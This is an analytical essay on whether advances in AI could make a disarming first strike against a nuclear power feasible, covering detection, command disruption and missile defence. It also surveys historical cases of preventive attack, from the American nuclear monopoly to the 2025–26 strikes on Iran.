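Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, described three ways to disarm a nuclear power in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could find and destroy a rival's weapons, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or build missile defences to stop whatever it fires back.

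### Finding and destroying the weapons

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them or hiding them. Silos, which are underground launch tubes, are hardened so that destroying one usually takes an almost direct hit, while submarines and truck-mounted missiles depend on concealment. Before the current AI boom, Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was already eroding both protections. ("Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.) According to Lieber, more accurate weapons have undercut hardening, and better remote sensing has undercut concealment. He and Press concluded that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

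Accuracy also affects how many people a strike would kill. An inaccurate missile needs a very large warhead to reliably destroy a silo, but an accurate one can use a small warhead that produces little fallout. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) draws on Lieber and Press to suggest that a future strike on a rival's whole arsenal might kill tens of thousands of people, rather than the millions a Cold War strike would have killed. That would weaken one moral restraint on attacking, but the attacker would still have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons at another country and hope that it had missed none of its targets.

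In the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were vulnerable. Their objection matters for the United States, but it offers little reassurance to a country like China, which relies more on missiles in silos and on trucks.

AI would probably help an attacker most against truck-mounted missile launchers. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Software trained on pictures of Chinese launchers, which the army parades through Beijing, could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search. The defender's countermeasures are often cheap and include nets over roads, dummy trucks, tunnels, and short moves at night or under cloud. In a crisis the defender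 could also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage, though its rival might take that for the start of a war.

In 2017, RAND brought together nuclear and AI specialists, who disagreed about whether AI could track a rival's launchers. Geist and Lohn (2018) report in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that one group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. A second group, which included an expert on AI systems that generate realistic fakes, thought states would be able to fool the trackers by exploiting weaknesses in machine learning.

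Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mostly on sound, and a modern submarine is very quiet compared with the ocean around it. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they have such trouble detecting each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, the magnetic disturbance caused by a steel hull, and satellite radar that detects wakes on the surface. Pimpale imagines dense constellations of satellites scanning the oceans with radar and lasers, and underwater drones following whatever the satellites detect.

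Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. Today's drones have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances, so an attacker would need an enormous number of them, and a rival could sabotage any sensors near its own coast. The defender could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

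However, navies have failed to keep their submarines hidden before. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States did not attack, but for years its submarines were far safer than the Soviet Union's.

### Why more data might not be enough

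The most detailed case against a disarming strike is *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by Edward Geist of RAND. In a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) explains that Geist thinks adding sensors and computers will not give an attacker a complete picture of a rival's forces.

One reason is that some of the data will be wrong or planted. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which sources to trust, and can't get one from more reports of the same doubtful quality.

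The other reason concerns sensor fusion, the combining of many sensors' reports into one picture. Suppose satellites have spotted 50 objects, each of which could be a real launcher or a decoy. There are 2^50 possible combinations, or about a million billion, and ten more objects would multiply that number by about a thousand. Programs don't normally check every combination, but Geist argues that for problems like this the computing needed grows faster than anyone can supply it.

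Lin points out two limits to this argument. The mathematics applies to the worst case, and many real situations may be easier. An approximate answer also often takes far less computing than an exact one. Both points would help a general fighting tanks much more than one planning a disarming strike, because an attacker whose approximate picture leaves out one submarine could lose dozens of cities. The defender can also push the problem towards the worst case by building more decoys.

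Geist expects AI to be especially good at deception. He calls the tools for it "fog-of-war machines". According to a review in Insight Turkey, they combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. The defender has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test its tricks against a simulated attack, while the attacker would have to plan without knowing which tricks to expect.

### How reliable a strike would have to be

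An attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons has only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of destroying them all. With 300 weapons, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need a chance of more than 99.96 per cent against each.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | All of 10 destroyed | All of 100 destroyed | All of 300 destroyed | Ten or more of 300 survive |
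|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never | 94% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% | almost never |

The last column matters if a few surviving weapons are not enough to deter. By Trump's standard of ten warheads, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance against each of 300 single-warhead missiles would nearly always succeed, although on average three would survive. Few governments would accept losing three cities. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought that holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. A surviving submarine could matter far more than a surviving missile, since one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance against each, there is a 40 per cent chance that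 at least one survives.

Independence is an unrealistic assumption because an attacker would probably use the same software and satellites against every target, so a decoy that fooled the system once would fool it everywhere. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the system works as designed and destroys each weapon with 99.9 per cent probability. In the other 10 per cent of cases, the defender has found a way to fool it, and the probability drops to 90.9 per cent. The average is still 99 per cent, but the attacker now destroys all 300 weapons about two times in three, compared with one time in twenty under independence. In the one case in ten where the defender succeeds, about 27 weapons survive on average.

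Complete success is much more likely when failures share a cause than when they are independent, and disaster is also more likely. Sceptics often multiply the chances as if they were independent, which can make a disarming strike look harder than it is. But the attacker can't measure the chance of a shared failure. It can test its sensors on its own trucks and submarines, but, as Fearon and Winter-Levy both stress, it can't rehearse the strike against the real target. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president might not believe the claim, or might believe it and still not risk the country on it.

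A single technical advance could also defeat many of the defender's weapons at once. A new way of detecting wakes, for example, could expose a country's whole submarine fleet, which is a good reason to keep several kinds of weapon. If an attacker needs separate methods to defeat missiles in silos, on trucks and on submarines, and each method has an independent 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that all three work is about 51 per cent. Britain lacks this protection because all its nuclear weapons are deployed on submarines.

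### Disabling command and communications

A country cannot retaliate if its launch orders never reach its surviving missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think cyberattack may be the most plausible way for AI to prevent retaliation, because a command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from more accurate missiles but still depends on communication networks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might destroy command posts unusually fast.

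Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons rely on old technology and are not networked, which makes them poor targets for hackers. The systems that transmit launch orders are more exposed. Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to hack warning systems outright, but could use software flaws found by AI to confuse or delay them, or to make officers doubt what they see.

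Fearon's main proposal is to air-gap these systems, physically separating them from outside networks. This would help but would not guarantee their security, since the Stuxnet worm infected Iranian machines that had no internet connection. Some links, especially those to submarines and trucks, have to use radio, and for these Fearon suggests strong encryption combined with random codes printed on paper. The same AI can also help defenders find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. According to War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command networks, although other military uses of AI have priority.

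Even a successful attack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily. Fearon concludes that the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that an attack on the command system would gain minutes or hours. That time could still be valuable, because the attacker would no longer have to hit every weapon at once and could search for those it had missed.

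Militaries already plan to stop missiles before they take off, which American officers call "left of launch". According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, the term seems to have first appeared in public in a 2014 memo by the heads of the army and navy. The article reports that the United States is increasingly using AI to predict launches. A government that acts on such predictions may attack a missile crew that was only taking part in an exercise.

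### Intercepting what survives

Missile defences can target a warhead as it coasts through space or the rocket while its engines are still burning. Once the warhead is in space, the defender has to use interceptors on decoys because it can't tell them from warheads. A burning rocket is slower and easier to see, but an interceptor has to be nearby to hit it. The defender must therefore spread interceptors around the planet, and at any moment most of them are too far away to reach the missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 of these interceptors.

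Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and the United States is already pursuing such a system in Golden Dome, its planned missile shield. If each missile requires 1,600 interceptors, a fleet of 30,000 could stop roughly 19 missiles launched together from one area, far fewer than China has.

But missile defences that would be hopeless against a full attack could still make a disarming strike more attractive, because they would only have to stop the missiles that survived it. Suppose a strike on 300 weapons has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, and defences have a four in five chance of stopping each missile fired back. If all these outcomes are independent, the defences raise the chance that nothing gets through from 5 to 55 per cent.

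Missile defence has traditionally cost more than attack. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add more missiles. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating engineering and paperwork. He then considers a $100,000 interceptor, which would make defence much cheaper than attack. But that would require a hundredfold cut, and a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

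Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies also suggest that a tenfold cut would be difficult. Research and overheads make up between 49 and 69 per cent of their spending. If AI made these free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require AI to remove at least two-thirds of the cost of materials, parts and factory work. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper, since a navigation device that sells for $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He also assumes that the trailing state's costs stay the same, which is doubtful for a country whose AI is only months behind.

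Fearon thinks the obstacles to a perfect missile defence are even greater than those to a disarming strike. Missiles that change course unpredictably would make sensor fusion much harder, and cheap decoys would make it harder still. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon adds that a country could smuggle bombs into its rival's territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

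A missile shield would also take years to build, and rivals could see it being built. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. A rival could use that time to build more missiles or to attack the unfinished system.

### Whether these limits would bind a superintelligence

All these judgments rest on current knowledge. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, warns that AI might also produce "unknown unknowns", superweapons that nobody can yet foresee. Winter-Levy also accepts that AI might invent methods that are hard to imagine now. The limits of one method don't always apply to others. Seawater will continue to block radar, but a satellite that detects a submarine's wake on the surface doesn't need to see through the water.

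Some limits seem firmer. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND paper by Geist and Alvin Moon that Fearon cites, looks for such limits in the laws of physics and in computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, builds on this work to suggest that people could design imperfect defences that would still slow and expose even a superintelligence.

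In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the Perry World House volume, Fearon suggests other limits on AI. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict the result, because it lacks the information. Nor could a computer predict whether a strike involving thousands of untested steps will succeed. Like Mazarr, Fearon expects manufacturing to slow down even a brilliant invention.

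Fearon also objects to arguments that place no limit on what AI could do. He compares them to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go along. If a defender could disconnect a launch system to keep AI from breaking into it, for example, someone could reply that AI might brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon has no answer to that reply, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in a world where AI could do this. He argues that if every threat is possible, the only rational policy is to destroy all advanced AI research everywhere at once. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

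Fearon is right that such arguments can't help a government choose between racing and restraint. But he hasn't shown that the real limits are where he puts them, and his confidence depends on setting aside highly effective mind control. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake is underrating what AI could do, and the second most common is imagining that it could do anything. A trailing state has reason to worry about AI that is far from all-powerful, such as AI that suddenly lets a rival's engineers work ten times as fast.

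### How fast the defender can adapt

Arguments that a disarming strike would fail mostly assume that the defender has time to respond. Lin finds it absurd to think a state would do nothing as its deterrent weakened. When radar exposed bombers, for instance, air forces jammed the radar and flew lower.

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast a threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster than the state adapts, a window of vulnerability opens. This could happen even with moderate progress if the defender's bureaucracy is slow. He thinks the least visible advances could open the largest windows. A rival would notice if the United States filled the oceans with sensors, but it might not notice a new program that extracted much more information from images the United States already had.

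The attacker would be slow to adopt new technology too. Armed forces have to test a new system, rewrite their plans and train people, and Winter-Levy expects these delays to persist even if the technology changes overnight. They would be especially long for an operation in which one mistake could lead to the destruction of the attacker's cities.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons protect a state only temporarily, which helps if the state can use the time to develop better protection. The essay therefore expects China to keep its deterrent, despite having far fewer warheads than Russia, because China has a strong AI industry of its own. Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI, so its position would gradually get worse. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

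The essay expects Russia to lose mainly through economic decline and political collapse, as the Soviet Union did. Fearon thinks AI-driven growth would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He cites North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite safe from invasion. Both could be right, since a country can be safe from invasion and still lose most of its influence. A trailing state would then have good reason to fear decline and much less reason to fear being disarmed. But nuclear threats are not a very believable response to a rival's economic growth.

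### The danger of partial gains

AI could cause a nuclear crisis even if it did not make a successful disarming strike possible. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising merely by looking capable, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. With a system that nearly works, the defender still has forces it could use or hurriedly protect, and neither side knows how a strike would turn out.

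The two sides will also treat that uncertainty differently. Suppose both believe a strike has a 20 per cent chance of disarming the trailing state. The leading state would then face an 80 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, so striking would be a terrible gamble. But the trailing state may find even a 20 per cent chance of being left helpless intolerable, and it can't be sure that its rival's estimate is that low. Fearon thinks improved prospects are unlikely to lead leaders to launch a planned first strike. He worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis.

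A larger arsenal is the simplest protection. If a state goes from 300 weapons to 600, and the attacker still has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of losing them all falls from about 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But the rival sees 300 more weapons that could be used against its own forces, and may build more in response. Pimpale adds that a leading state with cheaper production could afford this competition for longer.

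A state can disperse its weapons to make them harder to find, by sending more submarines to sea, keeping bombers in the air or moving missiles out of their bases. It then has more crews and convoys to protect from accidents and theft, and communicating with them is harder. Dispersal during a crisis also looks much like preparation for an attack. A rival already considering a disarming strike might hurry, knowing that its chance was disappearing.

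Launch on warning is meant to protect missiles in silos by firing them before an attack arrives. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, radars track what is coming, and officers pass their assessment to a leader who may have only minutes to decide. If this works, the enemy's missiles hit empty silos, however accurate they are. But the leader can't call the missiles back if the warning was false. The New Republic reports that a flock of geese was once mistaken for a Soviet attack during the Cold War. If a false alarm had a one in 200 chance of causing a launch each year, the chance of such a launch over 20 years would be about 10 per cent.

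AI could reduce or increase the risk that a state acts on a false alarm. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out a case for automation, in which AI makes early warning more accurate and helps a state respond to weapons that leave it very little time. A more accurate system would produce fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. But a frightened state may use it to justify deciding faster, and would then lose much of the benefit.

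Delegating launch authority helps a nuclear power retaliate after losing its leaders or communications. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might let more people order a launch if it feared that AI-guided drones could kill the president. An attacker would then gain less by killing one person. But if 20 commanders could launch, and each had a one in a thousand chance per year of doing so by mistake or without good reason, the yearly risk of at least one such launch would be about 2 per cent.

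A state could also let a machine decide whether to retaliate. The Soviet Union built the Dead Hand system so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Goldstein and Salib describe a version that would fire unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals. Under such a system, an intruder who cut communications to prevent retaliation would trigger a launch, and an ordinary technical fault might do the same.

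A government might want such a machine to make threats as well as to defend itself. In Fakti's *Armageddon on Autopilot*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz describe an experiment in which British members of parliament and members of the public read about a Russian invasion of Estonia. Participants found a Russian nuclear threat more convincing, and were more likely to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power can be relied on to do the same.

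The safest protections tend to take the longest to put in place. Building quieter submarines and new communication networks takes years, while a state that already has early-warning sensors can adopt launch on warning almost at once, and can delegate launch authority with a signed order. A government that expects to become vulnerable in ten years has time to choose the safer measures, but if it expects to be vulnerable within a year, it will probably choose the dangerous ones.

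## Historical cases of attacking a rival before it grew stronger

Since 1945, several governments have believed that a rival was about to acquire the atomic bomb and that this would permanently change the balance of power between them. They had to decide whether to attack while they still could. Archives and memoirs contain a fair amount about what these governments knew and why most of them did not attack.

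### The American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew this monopoly would not last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured preventive war, and for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb.

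American leaders expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the CIA put the most likely date of a first Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The United States also had few weapons, about 50 in the middle of 1948. The Harmon report, a 1949 military study, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It concluded that this would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. For most of the monopoly, then, the United States probably could not have won the preventive war that some people wanted.

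Talk of preventive war grew after the Soviet atomic test. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that such talk was much more common among American officials and officers than earlier historians had thought. In 1950 the secretary of the navy called publicly for a war to compel peace. The commandant of the Air War College told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. President Truman disowned the idea in a radio address, and the Air Force suspended the commandant.

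By 1954 the United States had well over a thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 150. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. The head of the army objected on moral grounds. Eisenhower, who had worried in 1953 about where a long arms race would lead, asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left a ruined and ungoverned territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By early 1955 his official policy ruled out preventive war.

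The Soviet Union then acquired the ability to destroy the United States, as the advocates of war had predicted, but it never attacked. Trachtenberg also argues that the changing balance influenced American policy even though neither side attacked. The United States was cautious in 1950 and 1951, when it thought its forces were too weak, but by 1953 it was more willing to escalate the Korean War. A leading state that thinks its advantage is temporary may therefore take more risks in other disputes, and its rival might not know why.

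### China's bomb

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than most of his advisers did. His government considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in saboteurs from Taiwan, according to Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

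The case for attacking weakened as officials examined it. A State Department study in April 1964 argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change very little, because the United States would remain far stronger and China would have strong reasons to be careful. An attack might also miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and China could rebuild. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, but they were willing to consider attacking the facilities if war with China broke out for other reasons.

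American officials were right to doubt their intelligence on China's nuclear program. In August the CIA had judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, but it tested one on 16 October. American analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but this one used enriched uranium from a plant whose progress they had underestimated. Within eight years President Nixon visited Beijing, seeking China as a partner against the Soviet Union.

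In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, and fighting spread over the following months. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use enormous nuclear weapons to end the Chinese danger. Another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, replied that a few bombs could not destroy such a large country, and that China would keep fighting.

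China had perhaps 50 nuclear weapons and no missiles that could reach Moscow, but an attacker could not be certain of destroying all the weapons. The United States also signaled that it would not welcome an attack, and Nixon privately told his advisers that letting China be smashed was against American interests. China agreed in October to reopen border talks. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have attacked or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. If they were bluffing, the threat achieved its aim, and a government's threat to sabotage a rival's AI could likewise be a bluff meant to force negotiations.

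### Attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israel's air force destroyed Osiraq, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq would otherwise build several nuclear bombs, and afterwards he said the raid had prevented another Holocaust. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services had opposed it, as had Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition. An election was three weeks away, and Begin feared that Peres would not act if he won. He also wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material.

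Osiraq was nominally a civilian reactor, and international inspectors monitored it. Fuhrmann reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. It is less clear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the Iraqi programme had been drifting before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a secret and much more determined one. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, it missed some because it did not know they existed.

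In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, since nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium. Bush thought the strike would be militarily easy but that bombing a country without warning or public justification would cause too much political damage. Israel bombed the reactor on its own that September. It stayed silent afterwards, so the Syrian government could avoid admitting what it had lost, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt the reactor.

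Preventive attack looks easiest in these cases. Each target country was years from a bomb, was much weaker than Israel and had a nuclear programme that depended on a single facility. Almost any change in these conditions would have made the decision to attack harder.

### Iran

By 2025 Iran had a dispersed nuclear programme, with some of its enrichment plants deep underground. American intelligence agencies judged that March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that Iran could build one within months, and President Trump dismissed his own intelligence director's view. In 2024 Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia Iran relied on to deter an attack. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the danger therefore seemed greater to its leaders than before, and attacking had become less risky. The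 United States joined nine days later and bombed three nuclear sites.

Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early American military assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could no longer verify where that uranium was, and Iran suspended cooperation with them.

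The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again at the end of February 2026. Later that year, Perry World House judged that their efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to give up the programme in negotiations had not yet succeeded.

The attack on Iran is probably a better guide to AI than the attack on Osiraq. The attackers had air superiority, years of intelligence and the ability to hit the most important sites, yet within nine months they decided they had to fight again. Leventoğlu and Slantchev raised this difficulty about wars that only delay a rival.

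### Cuba and the risk of war

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs wanted air strikes followed by an invasion. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, while American forces prepared to attack if it refused. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that Kennedy had put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two.

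Kennedy accepted that risk to prevent a change in the nuclear balance that might not have mattered much. The United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. On the first day of the crisis, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told his colleagues that the missiles in Cuba made no difference to the strategic balance, although the Joint Chiefs disagreed. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles there, and he was at least as worried about how it would look if he let them stay.

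The Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred tactical nuclear weapons and might have used some of them against an invasion. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a nuclear power might risk nuclear war to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. The crisis is good evidence of willingness to take risks, but weaker evidence of willingness to attack. Kennedy chose the option that left the next move to Khrushchev, and he made concessions to end the crisis. The Soviet Union was also behind in nuclear weapons, and Khrushchev put the missiles in Cuba partly as a cheap way to narrow the gap. The United States threatened war in response, even though it was ahead. A similar crisis over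 AI might begin with a trailing state doing something desperate that falls well short of an attack.

### The data on nuclear programmes

Individual cases can be misleading, because historians tend to write about the dramatic ones. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that had no nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do so if they had previously fought a violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged widely.

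Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for past violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. Ten years later, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and obtained the same figures. In a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, that coefficient would multiply the odds by about 17. If the odds were one in a thousand for a pair of states without such a conflict, they would be about 17 in a thousand for a pair with one. The 95 per cent interval for this multiplier runs from about 2 to over 100, so the effect is fairly certain to be positive but its size is very uncertain, as one would expect from so few events.

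In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. This seems to conflict with individual cases. The United States held back from bombing China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994 partly because of the military consequences it expected. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared international condemnation.

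The evidence conflicts less than it seems to, because a cost can decide one case without explaining the overall pattern. More importantly, none of the targets in the dataset could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the result is evidence that leaders will accept the costs a non-nuclear state can impose, but not that they would accept losing several cities.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in non-nuclear states, mostly during wars already under way. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in the Second World War, for example, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. Only a handful of attacks before 2025 came outside a war. All the targets were non-democracies, although several democracies had also built or considered building a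 bomb.

That last finding is hard to apply to the United States. Fuhrmann argues that autocrats face fewer constraints at home, so others expect them to be reckless with a bomb. An American or Israeli official might find this convincing, but Congress's power to restrain the president probably doesn't make Chinese leaders feel safer. The United States and China also have a history of violent conflict, having fought each other in Korea, but that war ended more than 70 years ago.

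### Declining great powers

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland studied wars among great powers from ancient Greece to the Second World War, along with several Cold War crises. He argues that the state that starts a major war is usually a dominant military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. Germany in 1914 is his best-known example. Its army was probably the best in Europe, but Russia had far more people and land and was industrialising quickly. A few weeks before the war, the chief of the German general staff told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win.

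Copeland thinks a declining state's willingness to attack depends on the number of great powers. When there are several, only a state clearly stronger than each of the others can hope to fight them all, so weaker states rarely start major wars. A declining state with only one rival may attack even if it is equal or somewhat inferior, because it has just one opponent to defeat. Copeland also thinks fear of decline made the Americans willing to raise the risk of war in the Cuban missile crisis.

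On this theory, the United States is at least as likely to attack as China, because it is the dominant power and would lose the most if China overtook it in AI. Burdette and Demelash reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning, rating an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI as more likely than one to prevent it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which counts against both arguments. But it had few bombs for most of that period and faced a huge Soviet army, while a state with a monopoly on AGI might have more confidence in its weapons.

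Historians still argue about how far fear of Russia explains Germany's choices in 1914. Studying only major wars also doesn't show how often great powers decline without fighting, as Britain did when it let the United States overtake it around 1900. The Soviet Union is a closer comparison with AI. In 1983 Ogarkov, who had argued with Grechko in 1969 and was now chief of the general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that his country could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution. He said those weapons depended on computers, and the Soviet defence ministry did not even have a computer in every office.

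The Soviet Union knew it was falling behind in the decisive technology of the time, yet within a decade it had given up its empire and dissolved without attacking anyone to stop its decline. Mikhail Gorbachev's own views had a lot to do with that, and another leader might have fought. But the Soviet Union also kept a nuclear force that could destroy the United States, so falling behind in technology did not threaten its survival. A trailing state that expected AI to neutralise its nuclear force could not count on that protection.

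### When the weaker side attacks

The usual scenario for AI has the weaker state attacking the stronger one. Few of the nuclear cases look like that.

| Would-be attacker and target | Stronger or weaker than the target | Target had nuclear weapons | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Stronger | From 1949 | No |
| United States, China, 1963–64 | Stronger | No | No |
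| Soviet Union, China, 1969 | Stronger | Yes | No |
| Israel, Iraq, 1981 | Stronger | No | Yes |
| Israel, Syria, 2007 | Stronger | No | Yes |
| Israel and United States, Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Stronger | No | Yes |
| Japan, United States, 1941 | Weaker | No | Yes |
| Iraq, Israel, 1991 | Weaker | Yes | Yes |

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which Karl Mueller uses as an example in his chapter for the Perry World House volume, is the best precedent for an attack on a rival nearing decisive AI capability. The United States had cut off most of Japan's oil, and the Japanese navy expected its strength to fall from about 70 per cent of the US Navy's in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944, because the Americans were building so many ships. Several Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war. They attacked anyway because the alternative was to abandon their conquests in China and accept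 lasting weakness, and because they hoped the Americans would settle for a compromise.

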